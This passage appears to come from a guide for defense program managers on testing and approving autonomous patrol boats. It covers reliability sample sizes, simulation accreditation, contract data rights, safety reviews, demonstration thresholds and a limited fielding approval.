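A test that permits no breaches is the shortest, but it rejects many good boats. A boat with 99.9 percent reliability, ten times better than a 99 percent requirement, would still fail the 230-encounter test about one time in five. The team can reduce this risk by permitting a breach and running a longer test. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula, in which N is the number of encounters and k is the number of failures:

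C = 1 − the sum, for i from 0 to k, of [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] × R^(N−i) × (1 − R)^i

Applied to a claim of 99 percent at 90 percent confidence, it gives these results:

| Breaches permitted | Encounters needed | Chance that a 99.9% boat passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 79% |
| 1 | 388 | 94% |
| 2 | 531 | 98% |

The team must choose a row before testing begins. Suppose it plans for 230 encounters, sees one breach and then extends the test to 388. A boat with exactly 99 percent reliability now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 10 percent to almost 15. The manager should state the number of permitted breaches in the test plan, and the decision authority should sign it.

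Earlier data can shorten the test. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), compares two plans that each permit one failure and have a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad system. The conventional plan needs 7,780 miles of testing and has a 58 percent risk of rejecting a good system. A Bayesian plan, which combines new results with what testers already know, needs 2,940 miles and has a 5 percent risk. The shorter test is valid only if the earlier data describe the same system in similar conditions. For the boats, using trials of an older detector in a quiet harbor would shorten the test but make its result less trustworthy.

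### When the formula does not apply

In a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, one participant complained that Kalra and Paddock had relied on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that they had made a straightforward statistical argument, "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Both points matter to a program manager, because the mathematics is sound but real test programs rarely keep the system and its use constant.

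Encounters may be too alike to count as independent tests. If the boats' team runs 10 encounters in an afternoon against the same ferry in the same light, the second success adds little evidence to the first. Suppose the 230 encounters come from 23 such afternoons, and every encounter within an afternoon has practically the same outcome. The team then has only 23 independent results, which support a claim of about 90.5 percent reliability.

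The developer may also have chosen the encounters. A developer who selects the routes, target vessels and weather can reach 230 encounters without including a hard case, even without intending to mislead. Government testers should draw encounters at random from traffic records for the patrol area and keep some secret until the day of the trial.

Conditions at sea may differ from those in the test. If 200 of the clean encounters took place in calm water and 30 in rough seas, the total of 230 is misleading for a boat that will patrol in winter. The rough-sea claim is based on only 30 trials, so it is still 92.6 percent. The manager should ask for a separate count for each set of operating conditions in which the boats behave differently.

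An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption that encounters in use will resemble those sampled in testing. A boat that is 99 percent reliable fails in one ordinary encounter in a hundred, but an enemy who discovers that its detector misses white hulls in low sun will arrange that encounter every time. Random sampling from peacetime traffic cannot measure this risk.

Finally, engineers may change the software during testing. If the first 115 encounters used one version and the next 115 another, the evidence for each version supports a claim of about 98 percent reliability. The team can combine the counts only if it shows that the change did not affect how the boat handles encounters.

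### Learning more from each trial

No program can test every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces can easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. The guidebook uses "test coverage" to mean the range of conditions and combinations in which testers understand the system. This differs from "code coverage", which is the share of a program's instructions that ran during a test. A contractor could report complete code coverage for an autonomous boat without ever testing it near a kayak at dusk.

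Designed experiments improve coverage by varying several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose the boats' testers want to study waves, sun angle, vessel size, approach direction and propeller condition, each at two settings, which makes 32 combinations. Testing a well-chosen 16 of them is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Each setting appears in eight of the 16 trials, so every trial contributes to all five comparisons.

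Varying one factor at a time would miss failures that occur only when factors combine. The calm-water guarantee fails when glare coincides with a fouled propeller, but a team that tested glare with a clean propeller, and then a fouled propeller at noon, would record two successes. Sixteen trials cannot establish 99 percent reliability, but the manager can use them to decide which conditions to test in the 230 trials. According to the department's guidebook, defense regulations require programs to use scientific test techniques of this kind.

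Boundary testing concentrates on the conditions where performance changes fastest. Automated tools find these conditions by running a simulation many times, and testers then check them at sea. In rough water, with a detector range of 250 meters, the braking calculation puts the boats' speed limit at about 7.1 meters per second in good light and 4.6 when glare interrupts the detector. Trials at 2 meters per second would almost all succeed, so testers would learn little from them. A few trials at 4, 4.5 and 5 meters per second in low sun would show whether the calculated limit for glare is right.

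In adversarial testing, people or software search for failures as an enemy would. A team could approach the boats out of the sun, hide a small craft behind a larger one or jam satellite navigation. The results do not belong in the sample-size formula because the team picked those encounters for being hard. If the boats fail in ten of 40 such attempts, that does not mean they fail a quarter of the time. Engineers then have ten faults to fix, and the decision authority should see which remain. Finding no failures is reassuring only if the searchers were skilled and had enough time.

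The stop monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. The department's guidebook advises that a validated runtime monitor reduces the strength of evidence needed for certification. With the monitor in place, a breach occurs only if the planner gets into trouble and the monitor fails to stop the boat. Suppose the monitor never has to intervene in 299 encounters, and then stops the boat in all of 29 trials that begin with a planner failure. These results show, each with 95 percent confidence, that the planner fails in at most 1 encounter in 100 and that the monitor misses at most 1 planner failure in 10. Together they support a breach rate of at most 1 in 1,000, with at least 90 percent confidence, after 328 trials instead of 2,302.

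However, the 29 monitor trials must resemble the planner's real failures. The monitor will do well if testers order the planner to steer at a visible ferry. But if the planner and monitor share a detector that can miss a vessel, both can fail together, and the reduction in testing is no longer justified.

### Accrediting a simulation

Simulation can cover far more conditions than sea trials, including encounters that would be dangerous to stage. The department's guidebook recommends it as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Testers use it to examine many scenarios, then repeat a small number in the real world to check the results. Simulation can be slow, because some decision software runs realistically only at normal speed, so a simulated hour takes an hour.

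The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for simulations whose results replace required live data in operational testing. The manual applies to every acquisition pathway, so a middle-tier program cannot ignore it. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a stated use, and it does not cover other uses. For the boats, the process could run as follows:

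1. The team states the use: predicting the closest distance to one other vessel, in daylight, with waves up to half a meter.
2. The operational test agency, which accredits simulations for operational testing, sets the largest error it will accept. It does this at the start, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.
3. The simulation's manager lists the outcomes to compare, the conditions to vary and those that will stay fixed, and uses statistics to justify the number of live trials.
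4. Engineers predict the result of each planned encounter, and testers then run the same encounters at sea.
5. The agency compares the two and accredits the simulation only for the conditions in which it met the standard.

Engineers must not validate a simulation with the data they used to build, fit or train it. If they adjust the simulated braking rate to match 20 stopping trials, they need other trials to show that the adjustment works. The boats' manager therefore has to budget for two sets of live data.

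Comparing averages is not enough. In this invented comparison, the team has run 20 matched encounters:

| | Simulation | Sea trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance | 142 m | 131 m |
| Standard deviation | 8 m | 19 m |
| Chance of less than 100 m, if distances follow a bell curve | Less than 1 in a million | About 5% |

The averages differ by only 11 meters, but the sea trials vary much more and imply a breach in about one encounter in 20. Even at that rate, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that all 20 live encounters would pass without a breach, so a team that counted only breaches could miss the problem. The department's guidebook accordingly calls for testers to compare variability as well as the mean.

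The manual also requires estimates of the uncertainty from both random and systematic error. Running the simulation more times reduces random error, which makes the result more precise, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, such as that from a wrong braking rate. The result can therefore be wrong even after a million simulated encounters.

Where live data are missing, engineers can sometimes extrapolate from physical laws, test the parts of a model separately or ask experts to review it. These methods might justify predicting how a heavier fuel load affects braking, but they are much less convincing for a detector with no data from fog. According to the manual, missing data may prevent accreditation. The program manager also has to write government access to the contractor's models into the contract, because access may be difficult to obtain later. The Department of Defense's *Modeling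 and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), written jointly by the developmental and operational test offices, gives further guidance.

### How far simulations differ from reality

Published comparisons suggest that engineers can model a boat's movement well. *Solgenia* (2025) describes a test vessel that researchers ran on the Rhine and in a simulation connected to real control hardware. In one experiment, the real vessel followed its path 0.34 meters less accurately than the simulated one and used 4.2 kilojoules more energy. In another, the differences were 0.17 meters and 2.1 kilojoules. These differences hardly matter beside a 100-meter limit, but they only concern how well the vessel follows a given path, not whether it detects a kayak.

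In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) tested a learned controller on a 1.35-meter catamaran that collects floating waste. They trained the controller entirely in simulation, then ran matched trials in a second simulator and on the water under 14 kinds of disturbance. The controller reached its targets to within centimeters. It performed worse on the water mainly because of an inaccurate model of how the motors respond. The team had found, for instance, that a control chip limited how quickly motor commands could change. On the patrol boats, a similar limit would add to the two-second delay in the braking calculation.

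*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems for small cars on matched indoor courses with obstacles. It compared four setups: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car with simulated objects added to its real sensor data, and a fully real test. Full simulation understated how much real behavior varied. Differences in sensor data changed the cars' behavior more than differences in how the cars moved.

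The two findings are compatible. Batista and colleagues designed a software stand-in for the camera that works both in simulation and on the water, so they could separate errors in movement from errors in perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the sensors directly. The patrol boats need both comparisons, but more of the money should go to the detector because it has to recognize vessels in spray and glare.

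The car study also supports a compromise between real and simulated testing, because the setup that added simulated objects to real sensor data came closest to the fully real tests. The Department of Defense recommends mixed testing of this kind, called live, virtual and constructive, which combines real equipment, people operating simulated equipment, and fully simulated forces. For example, a real patrol boat could cross an empty range while software inserts a ferry into its camera images. The boat would brake in real waves, and nobody would be in danger if it failed. However, the evidence comes from a model car in two rooms, with a depth sensor that reached 5 meters, so the boats' team would have to check that inserted vessels look real at 300 meters.

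Simulations tend to be least dependable for failures, the cases that matter most. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple driving simulator with a more detailed one. They agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but mostly on scenarios without a failure. Only 1.7 percent of all scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. The study did not compare either simulator with real roads, so it cannot show which was right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, and that failures found in simulation may not all occur on the real vehicle.

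Even a report of zero collisions needs checking. According to its documentation, the maritime simulator in *JaxNaviSim* (2026) can miss collisions because it checks for contact only every 10 seconds. A patrol boat at top speed covers 100 meters in that time. The documentation also states that results from three separately trained controllers show how much training varies, and are not confidence intervals for real deployments. Similarly, the boats' contractor cannot obtain 2,995 independent trials by running one simulated harbor 2,995 times.

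### Why a rising curve is not proof

Program offices often chart performance over time. To build a performance growth curve, testers choose a measure such as breaches, losses of control or wrong decisions, plot it for successive versions and fit a trend line. The department's guidebook recommends these curves for estimating when a system will be ready and for spotting one that is falling behind.

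Suppose four successive builds of the boats' software each go through 100 encounters:

| Build | Breaches in 100 encounters | Observed reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 92% |
| B | 4 | 96% |
| C | 2 | 98% |
| D | 1 | 99% |

The breaches halve with each build, and build D's observed success rate reaches the required 99 percent. But one breach in 100 encounters supports a reliability claim of only about 96.2 percent at 90 percent confidence, which would allow almost eight breaches a day across the fleet. The first 300 encounters cannot raise that figure because they tested software that the navy will not field.

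The curve can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. Engineers may have fixed only the failures that occur in the test set's encounters, or testers may have moved to a calmer range for the summer. The department's guidebook warns that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. The boats' testers should repeat some encounters with every build so that results can be compared, and add new ones that the engineers have not seen.

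A growth curve is most useful for deciding when to run the formal test. A build with exactly 99 percent reliability has a 10 percent chance of completing 230 encounters without a breach, while one with 99.9 percent has a 79 percent chance. If the manager books the range as soon as the curve reaches 99 percent, the boats will probably fail the test. The growth target should be well above the requirement, and the schedule should leave time to reach it.

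## Evidence to require before and during prototyping

The boats' manager now has a limit to test, conditions to test it in and a number of trials to run. These help only if an official who can refuse the next commitment sees the results first. The middle-tier rules don't schedule any reviews between a prototype's entry and its outcome, so the manager can add three.

| Review | Decision |
|---|---|
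| Contract review | Whether to sign the prototype contract |
| Live-test review | Whether a boat may run with nobody aboard to take the helm |
| Demonstration review | Whether the design goes forward to fielding, and for which conditions |

The test strategy is a good place to record the three reviews. Instruction 5000.98, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires each strategy to include an "integrated decision support key", which matches a program's decisions, including "gate reviews", with the test data they need. Once the three reviews are in the key, dropping one requires changing the strategy.

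The Department of the Air Force's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2021) goes further. It requires an acquisition strategy to give the timing, criteria and scope of decision reviews, with "guardrails" that define success and trigger a report to the decision authority. These rules do not bind the Navy, and they predate the 2024 changes to the middle tier, but the boats' manager can still use them.

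### Before the prototype contract

The manager has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, while several firms are still competing. The DoD instruction also requires a test strategy and the relevant test plans for entry to the middle tier. A program as small as the boats needs both, though it only has to file a signed memorandum centrally. If the operational test director oversees the program, approval is due by the end of the planning phase. It therefore makes sense to hold the contract review and the entry decision together.

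In these tables, "recommended" marks evidence that no department-wide rule requires.

| Evidence | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testable statement of behavior | Test team, including future users | Required: the team must confirm that requirements are measurable and testable |
| Draft operating envelope | Future users and the operational test agency | Recommended |
| Hazard list, with a constraint for each hazard | A safety engineer from outside the program office | Recommended; the strategy must include a plan for evaluating safety |
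| Test strategy | Operational test agency | Required |
| Contract terms for testing | Testers and the contracting officer | Partly required |

Requirements for autonomous behavior are often subjective, incomplete or untestable, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems. For the boats, the manager can combine the distance limit, the envelope and the reliability target in one testable statement: "In daylight, with visibility of at least 2 kilometers and waves up to half a meter, a moving boat shall keep 100 meters from every other vessel in at least 99 percent of encounters, shown at 90 percent confidence." A requirement can also be too narrow. If the contract requires only that the boats detect ferries at 310 meters, a boat that never detects kayaks can still pass.

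A companion manual, 5000.101, which DoD (2024) issued on the same day, adds requirements for AI. The test strategy must include a "data card" describing how the developer collected and processed each dataset, and a "model card" giving each model's abilities, limits and performance. It must also explain how testers will build and maintain an independent test set, and how they will evaluate people and machines working together. (Anyone looking for the manual should know that Instruction 5000.98 cites it under a different number, 5000.97.)

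The manual covers the boats' detector, which learned from labeled images, but not generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If the contractor trains the planner with reinforcement learning in a simulator, the manual's access rules do not cover it, so the manager has to get the same access through the contract.

| Contract term | What the government should get | What happens later without it |
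|---|---|---|
| Data and models | Training data, trained networks and training settings, with the right to use them in tests | Testers cannot tell whether their "unseen" images were in the training set |
| Versions | Access to the contractor's version records, and notice of every change | Nobody can show that the boat runs the software that passed the simulations |
| Logs | Time-stamped records of what the detector reported, what the planner ordered and when a person or the monitor took over | Failures in the demonstration stay unexplained |
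| Government testing | Boats and support for a set number of days, in conditions the contractor does not know beforehand | The contractor chooses the weather and the traffic |
| Interfaces | Technical descriptions of the connections, and software that imitates the components | Testers cannot insert simulated vessels or try the detector on another boat |

The DoD manual tells testers to work with the manager on contract terms for data, models, version records, safety documents and interfaces. It also makes the manager responsible for getting the developer's datasets, trained models and associated data rights to the test team. The omissions most likely to cause problems for the boats are that it does not list onboard logs among the contract terms or set a number of days for government trials. Under the DoD instruction, a test is incomplete if required data are lost or were never gathered, unless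 the operational test director waives the requirement, so a missing log can leave a test incomplete even after weeks of trials.

Suppose the contract requires "test reports" instead of logs. Thirty months later, a watch officer takes over a boat as it nears a ferry, and the contractor reports "operator intervened, no contact". The testers need to know whether the detector lost the ferry or the planner misjudged its speed. The contractor has that information, and because the boats are already built, it can name its price. The decision authority then has to delay the review or decide without knowing the cause.

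Contractors can reasonably object to handing over everything. A firm that has spent its own money on a detector does not want a competitor to see it, and a good commercial supplier may turn down the work. The manager can offer to have testers inspect the models on the contractor's premises, with no right to pass them on. Raw logs and independent trials should not be negotiable, since nothing else can replace them. AFACPO notes that a November 2025 manual, number 5010.12, standardizes how the department acquires, inspects and protects technical data and software from contractors, replacing a 1993 version.

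Testers need to see the draft contract early enough to change it. The DoD instruction tells managers to include the test team when writing the acquisition strategy and contracts. GAO found the department's wider policies weaker on this point and recommended that they require input from both developmental and operational testers. The department agreed, and as of March 2026 it planned to revise its test and engineering policies by the end of the year. As of June 2026, DAU's change log still listed the December 2024 edition of Instruction 5000.98, so the manager should check for a newer one.

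The decision authority should refuse to sign if no bidder will accept government trials and share raw logs, or if the testers cannot describe a trial that the boats could fail. A shortage of test money is a reason to narrow the program. For example, if the budget covers enough encounters only in calm water, the contract should specify a calm-water boat.

### Trying the risky part on another vehicle

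Before its own boats are ready, the program can test the autonomy software on a surrogate platform, a stand-in for the real vehicle. This lets engineers test the software separately from a new hull or airframe. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a progression for aircraft software from a physics simulation to a small drone, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. The boats' software could move from simulation to a crewed workboat, then to a prototype with a safety crew. Each move is much easier if the components connect the same way on every vehicle, which is one reason to specify interfaces in the contract.

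A Navy-led team describes a low-cost surrogate test in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). The team flew the test on September 13, 2025 with NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California to help mature a device that ends a missile's flight if the missile strays toward people. Older systems rely on a person on the ground to send the command. The new device determines on board whether to end the flight, using satellite positioning and rules loaded beforehand.

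The team installed the device and a new telemetry radio on a crewed NASA airplane that stood in for the missile. The crew deliberately flew across virtual boundaries. The device issued termination commands after the crossings and when testers simulated a loss of satellite navigation. It also disabled itself after passing a preset gate, as its rules required. The radio link captured more than 99.99 percent of the data, and the few gaps occurred when the airplane banked and blocked its own antenna. Agte and colleagues report that the testing cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods, but they give no amounts.

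They also report that the flight raised the technology's readiness level, but do not give the level before or after. They call the setting a "relevant flight environment", the wording used for levels 5 and 6. A rating team would still have to judge how closely an airplane resembles a missile, which flies faster and shakes its equipment differently. Agte and colleagues acknowledge that the mounting differed, but argue that the device handled the same data flows as it would in a weapon. They do not report how many times the airplane crossed a boundary, so reliability cannot be estimated from the flight. The flight showed that the device could recognize a violation and send the command, but not that a missile would then come down safely.

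For the boats, this is encouraging evidence about components like the stop monitor, which also follows fixed rules, but not about whether a learned system will detect a kayak. The manager could put the monitor on a crewed workboat and have the helmsman cross a virtual boundary a hundred times in a few days. This would test the monitor's logic and timing at little cost, though it wouldn't measure how quickly the patrol boats brake.

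The flight also did not depend on any missile program's schedule. Agte and colleagues argue that pressure to pass milestone reviews discourages managers from trying new technology, because one failed component can delay everything else. In a separate experiment, engineers have room to fail, redesign and try again. The boats' manager could fund the workboat trials before the contract review and give the results to all the bidders.

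### Before a boat runs with nobody aboard

Until the live-test review, a safety crew can take the helm. Reviewers then decide whether to remove that protection on a controlled range.

| Evidence | Result to require | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No breach inside the draft envelope | Test team, with scenarios of its own | The strategy must cover simulation; this result is recommended |
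| Detector and planner together | Trials with a safety crew, the planner steering by the detector's reports | Government testers | Recommended |
| Stop monitor and remote stop | 299 stops by each without a failure, safety crew aboard | Government testers | Recommended |
| Range safety approval | A marked area, with enough room to stop inside it | The range's safety office | The range's own rules |
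| Accepted hazards | A signed decision on each remaining hazard | Decision authority for high risks | Safety documents required before operational tests |
| Fixed software version | One identifier per component, and no retraining during the trials | Testers, on the boat itself | Test plans must state when models are trained; the freeze is recommended |

Simulation should start with encounters others have used, so that the contractor cannot pick easy ones. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) describes the 22 Imazu scenarios, which researchers widely use to compare collision-avoidance software. They cover common situations with a high collision risk, and one of the measures is the minimum passing distance, which suits the 100-meter limit. The framework adds weather that degrades the sensors and shallow water that restricts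 where a ship can go.

The contractor may have tuned the planner to these well-known scenarios, so the test team should also use software to search for new failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes such a search for a ship that meets two others. The search varies the vessels' paths to find combinations that end in a collision, and testers don't need to know how the avoidance software works. The software in the case study could respond to only one threat at a time. Because the researchers already knew of this flaw, the study is limited evidence that a search will reveal unknown ones. But the boats' planner could easily have the same flaw and turn away from a ferry toward a kayak. If the search finds such a case, the first live trials should involve only one other vessel at a time until engineers have fixed the flaw.

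The stop controls deserve the most live testing because everything else on the range depends on them. Each control needs 299 trials to support 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, which would take about ten hours at about two minutes per trial. One unexplained failure should postpone the uncrewed run.

The range's safety office needs to know how far a boat could travel if its monitor failed. If a safety officer takes 5 seconds to notice and press the remote stop, and the command takes another 2 seconds to take effect, a boat moving at 10 meters per second covers 70 meters before it starts braking and another 50 while braking. Adding 20 meters for position error brings the total to 140 meters, so the boat's permitted area must end at least that far inside the edge of the range. The boat should also stop by itself after 3 seconds without a radio signal. If both the remote stop and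 the automatic stop failed, a separate device similar to the one on the NASA airplane would cut the engine at the boundary. A boat without power drifts, so a tow boat should be standing by.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the department's test safety policies should reflect the different risk to human life when a system is uncrewed. This is sensible for the patrol boats and might justify harder trials than a range would allow with people aboard. But people on the other vessel face the same risk whether or not the patrol boat has a crew. The first trials should therefore use remotely controlled target boats, so that testers can approach the 100-meter limit without endangering anyone.

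Someone must accept the remaining risk in writing. The DoD instruction directs managers to give operational testers the safety documents before tests that may affect safety. The Department of the Air Force more specifically requires officials to accept known hazards before exposing people to them. The decision authority accepts high risks and the manager accepts the others, both with advance approval from the owner of the requirement. The boats' manager should follow the Air Force rule even for a developmental trial.

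Under a software freeze, engineers can still fix a fault the same evening, but the new version has to pass the simulations and a sample of the stop trials before it goes back on the water. Testers should compare a digital fingerprint of the software on the boat with the one in the simulation report. If the two differ, the run does not go ahead.

### Demonstrations and tests

A test gives a system a real chance to fail and measures how often it does. If a contractor shows officials a boat avoiding a ferry and calls the event a successful test, it is still a demonstration, because it shows only that the boat can avoid a ferry.

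| | Experiment | Demonstration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out what happens | Show that something can work | Measure how well and how often it works |
| Who chooses the conditions | Engineers and testers | Usually the program or contractor | Users and independent testers |
| Standard for success | May change during the work | Often informal | Fixed beforehand |
| Use at a review | Shows what to study next | Shows that the idea is feasible | Supports a claim about performance |

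All three are useful, provided nobody presents one as another. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes experimentation as discovery, not certification, and advises testers to keep the success criteria flexible. That advice suits the workboat trials but not a decision to buy 20 boats, because a team that can revise the criteria after seeing the results will nearly always meet them.

The official terms blur the distinction because an "operational demonstration" in the middle tier is a form of operational testing. The DoD instruction sets two standards for it. If the prototype will move to another pathway, including rapid fielding, the demonstration supports a preliminary evaluation. If the prototype will go straight into service, the test agency must run the demonstration like a full initial operational test. This requires boats representative of those the unit will use, trained operators,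 realistic combat conditions and every connected system needed for the mission.

The boats are heading for rapid fielding, so the lighter demonstration standard applies. But a unit might want to keep the prototypes, which would require a more demanding demonstration. The manager should settle whether a unit will keep them by the time of the two-year transition plan, while there is still time to prepare for that demonstration.

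Some rules apply to both kinds. Contractor employees may take part only as far as they would in real operations. If an engineer restarts the detector twice a day during the trials but no engineer will go on patrol, the results won't show how well the detector will work on patrol. Users also choose the test conditions, in coordination with the independent test agency, and these must represent the intended range of operations, under the Department of Defense's definition of an operational environment. The Department of the Air Force also requires the decision authority to certify, before final testing, that users had enough say for the test to count as "operationally relevant".

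### After the operational demonstration

The demonstration review needs results that nobody can reinterpret to fit a deadline.

| Evidence | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Results against thresholds set beforehand | Operational test agency | The confidence level must be set beforehand; numerical pass marks are recommended |
| Every human intervention, with its time and reason | Testers, from the logs | Recommended |
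| An explanation of each failure | Deficiency review board, with an outside engineer | The manager must track deficiencies and hold regular boards; the outside engineer is recommended |
| Encounters that the crew and contractor did not know about beforehand | Operational test agency | Recommended |
| The test agency's report, including the test's limitations | Decision authority | Required |

In the hypothetical demonstration, three prototype boats operate from three harbors for 12 weeks, running version 2.5 of the detector, version 1.9 of the planner and version 1.2 of the stop monitor. The watch officer's screen shows these three boats and 17 simulated ones, because an officer watching only three boats would notice problems sooner than one supervising the whole fleet, which would make the results look better than they should.

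The test plan requires 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence in both calm water and rough seas. It permits one failure in 388 encounters in each condition. A failure is a breach or an encounter in which a person takes over.

| Measure | Threshold | Calm water | Rough seas, up to 4.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Counted as failures | 1 | 1 |
| Human takeovers | Counted as failures | 0 | 9 |
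| Total failures in 388 encounters | No more than 1 | 1: pass | 10: fail |
| Needless stops | No more than one per 50 boat-hours | 5 in 400 hours: pass | 25 in 400 hours: fail |
| Officer responds to an alert within 30 seconds | At least 36 of 40 | 38: pass | 31: fail |
| Encounters not announced beforehand | At least 194 | 206: pass | 200: pass |

If the team counted only breaches, the boats would appear to have performed equally well in both conditions. A contractor could truthfully report one breach in 388 rough-water encounters and claim a pass. If takeovers are counted too, the boats handled 97.4 percent of those encounters by themselves, and the evidence supports a claim of only about 96 percent.

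The contractor might object that a nervous officer took over when the boat was about to stop anyway. The test team can check this in the logs. Suppose the boat had already begun to brake in two of the nine cases, and in the other seven the detector had lost the other vessel behind spray. Removing the two would leave eight failures, but the team should keep the official count at ten because it agreed on the rule before anyone knew whom the rule would favor.

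Eight of the ten rough-water failures came from the 200 unannounced encounters and two from the 188 announced ones. This may mean crews prepared for encounters they knew were coming. Ten failures are too few to be sure, since chance alone would put eight or more of the ten in the unannounced group about one time in 15. The difference is still a good reason to make more of the next trials unannounced.

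The calm-water breach has a different cause. A launch came out from behind a moored barge 180 meters away, when the boat needed 310 meters to stop in time. A better detector would not have helped, because the barge blocked the camera's view of the launch. The boats could slow to 2.9 meters per second wherever they can see only 180 meters, or stay farther from anything that hides traffic, but the breach would remain in the count.

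The decision authority should have agreed on the meaning of each possible outcome before the trials:

- **Continue:** both conditions meet every threshold, and engineers can explain any failure.
- **Continue within a smaller envelope:** one condition passes, and the boats or their crews can tell when they are about to leave it.
- **Repeat:** data are missing, the software changed during the trials, or engineers have a specific remedy for a failure.
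- **Stop:** calm water fails with no remedy that fits the remaining time and money, or the stop monitor fails for reasons nobody can explain.

Here the results call for a smaller envelope now and a repeat in rough seas. The boats can measure waves, so they can recognize the edge of the calm-water envelope. They cannot leave the sea when the weather changes, however, and the decision has to cover the trip home. It could read:

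> The decision authority accepts the calm-water results for detector 2.5, planner 1.9 and stop monitor 1.2. The manager may prepare a rapid fielding program for patrols in daylight, with visibility of at least 2 kilometers and waves up to 0.5 meters. The boats must keep at least 310 meters from moored ships and headlands that could hide traffic. They must turn for home when waves reach 0.4 meters. The unit may not send out more boats than it has shown it can steer home by remote control. The boats may not patrol in waves above 0.5 meters. The contractor may submit one new version for a repeat of the rough-water trials, with 388 new encounters and the same thresholds. If that version fails, the decision authority will ask the sponsor to remove rough water from the requirement. The prototyping program stays open until the repeat is over.

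The limit of one repeat matters because a contractor with unlimited attempts would eventually pass by luck. The restriction to calm water also fits the Department of the Air Force's rule that, by the end of testing, a manager must have resolved every major risk that has no workaround. Spray on the lens has a workaround, which is to stay in port in bad weather, but only if the navy can accept boats that do so.

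The manager should hold the repeat before the decision authority signs the outcome memorandum, because that signature completes the prototyping program. Under the Department of Defense's middle-tier instruction, the service then has 60 days to submit the memorandum, an assessment of the test results and the final program data.

If the decision authority stops the program, it must notify the acquisition under secretary's office within seven days, and that office has 30 days to tell Congress the contract's original value, the total funds awarded and the reason for ending the program. Shrinking the envelope requires no such notice, so officials may be tempted to keep doing it when they should cancel the boat. To guard against this, the users should state in the test strategy the smallest envelope worth having, such as 150 patrol days a year. If the calm-water boats cannot reach that figure,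 the decision authority should stop the program.

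## Evidence to require before fielding and after each software change

At the demonstration review, the decision authority allowed the manager to prepare a fielding program for calm water. Sending boats on real patrols requires another decision. That decision should approve a stated software version for stated tasks within a stated operating envelope, because "the boats are ready" is too vague. Under the AI principles in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, a reliable AI capability likewise has "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing covers those uses throughout the system's life.

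For the boats, the approval could read:

> The decision authority approves detector 2.5, planner 1.9 and stop monitor 1.2 on production boats 1 and 2 for transit to and from the patrol area and for patrol within it. The approval covers daylight, visibility of at least 2 kilometers, waves up to 0.5 meters, and areas where other vessels travel at no more than 10 meters per second. The boats must turn for home when waves reach 0.4 meters and stay at least 310 meters from anything that could hide traffic. A later software version counts as approved only after the retest agreed for that kind of change. The approval ends after 12 months.

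The approval covers only two boats because the calm-water trials support a claim of only 99 percent reliability, or one breach of the 100-meter limit in every 100 encounters. If the navy will accept one breach every five days, it can allow 20 encounters a day, which is two boats with 10 encounters each. It can add more boats when the evidence improves.

### What the reviewers should see

Directive 3000.09 binds the program only if the boats carry weapons, but most of its pre-fielding checks make sense for unarmed boats too.

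| Evidence | What it should show for the boats | Directive's rule for armed boats |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test results | Ordinary watch crews get the calm-water results without contractor help, and production boats match the prototypes | Tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Limits and fallback | 299 clean stops on production boats, and an automatic stop when the radio link fails | Protections against failure in place |
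| Cyber tests | A team acting as the enemy cannot load software or send a false command | Repeated cyber testing |
| Operator training | Officers correctly predict a boat's next action in at least 18 of 20 situations | Service certifies that operators have trained |
| Legal review | Lawyers have checked the approved tasks, including against the rules for avoiding collisions | Legal review complete |
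| Monitoring plan | Named people, data sources and limits that trigger suspension | Monitoring in place |
| Risk acceptance | One named official has signed for the remaining risk | No separate signature, but three senior officials approve the weapon |

The trials used prototypes, so reviewers need some measurements from production boats. For example, if the shipyard mounts the camera 30 centimeters lower, waves will hide small vessels sooner, even though the software is identical. A few days of trials are enough to compare the production boats' braking, delay and detection range with the prototypes' figures.

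An attendance record from a training course is weak evidence that an officer understands the boats. Testers can pause a simulated patrol and ask the officer what the boat will do next, for example when a ferry appears behind it in a channel. Cyber testers should attack the update process as well as the radio link, because anyone who can load software onto a boat can replace the approved version.

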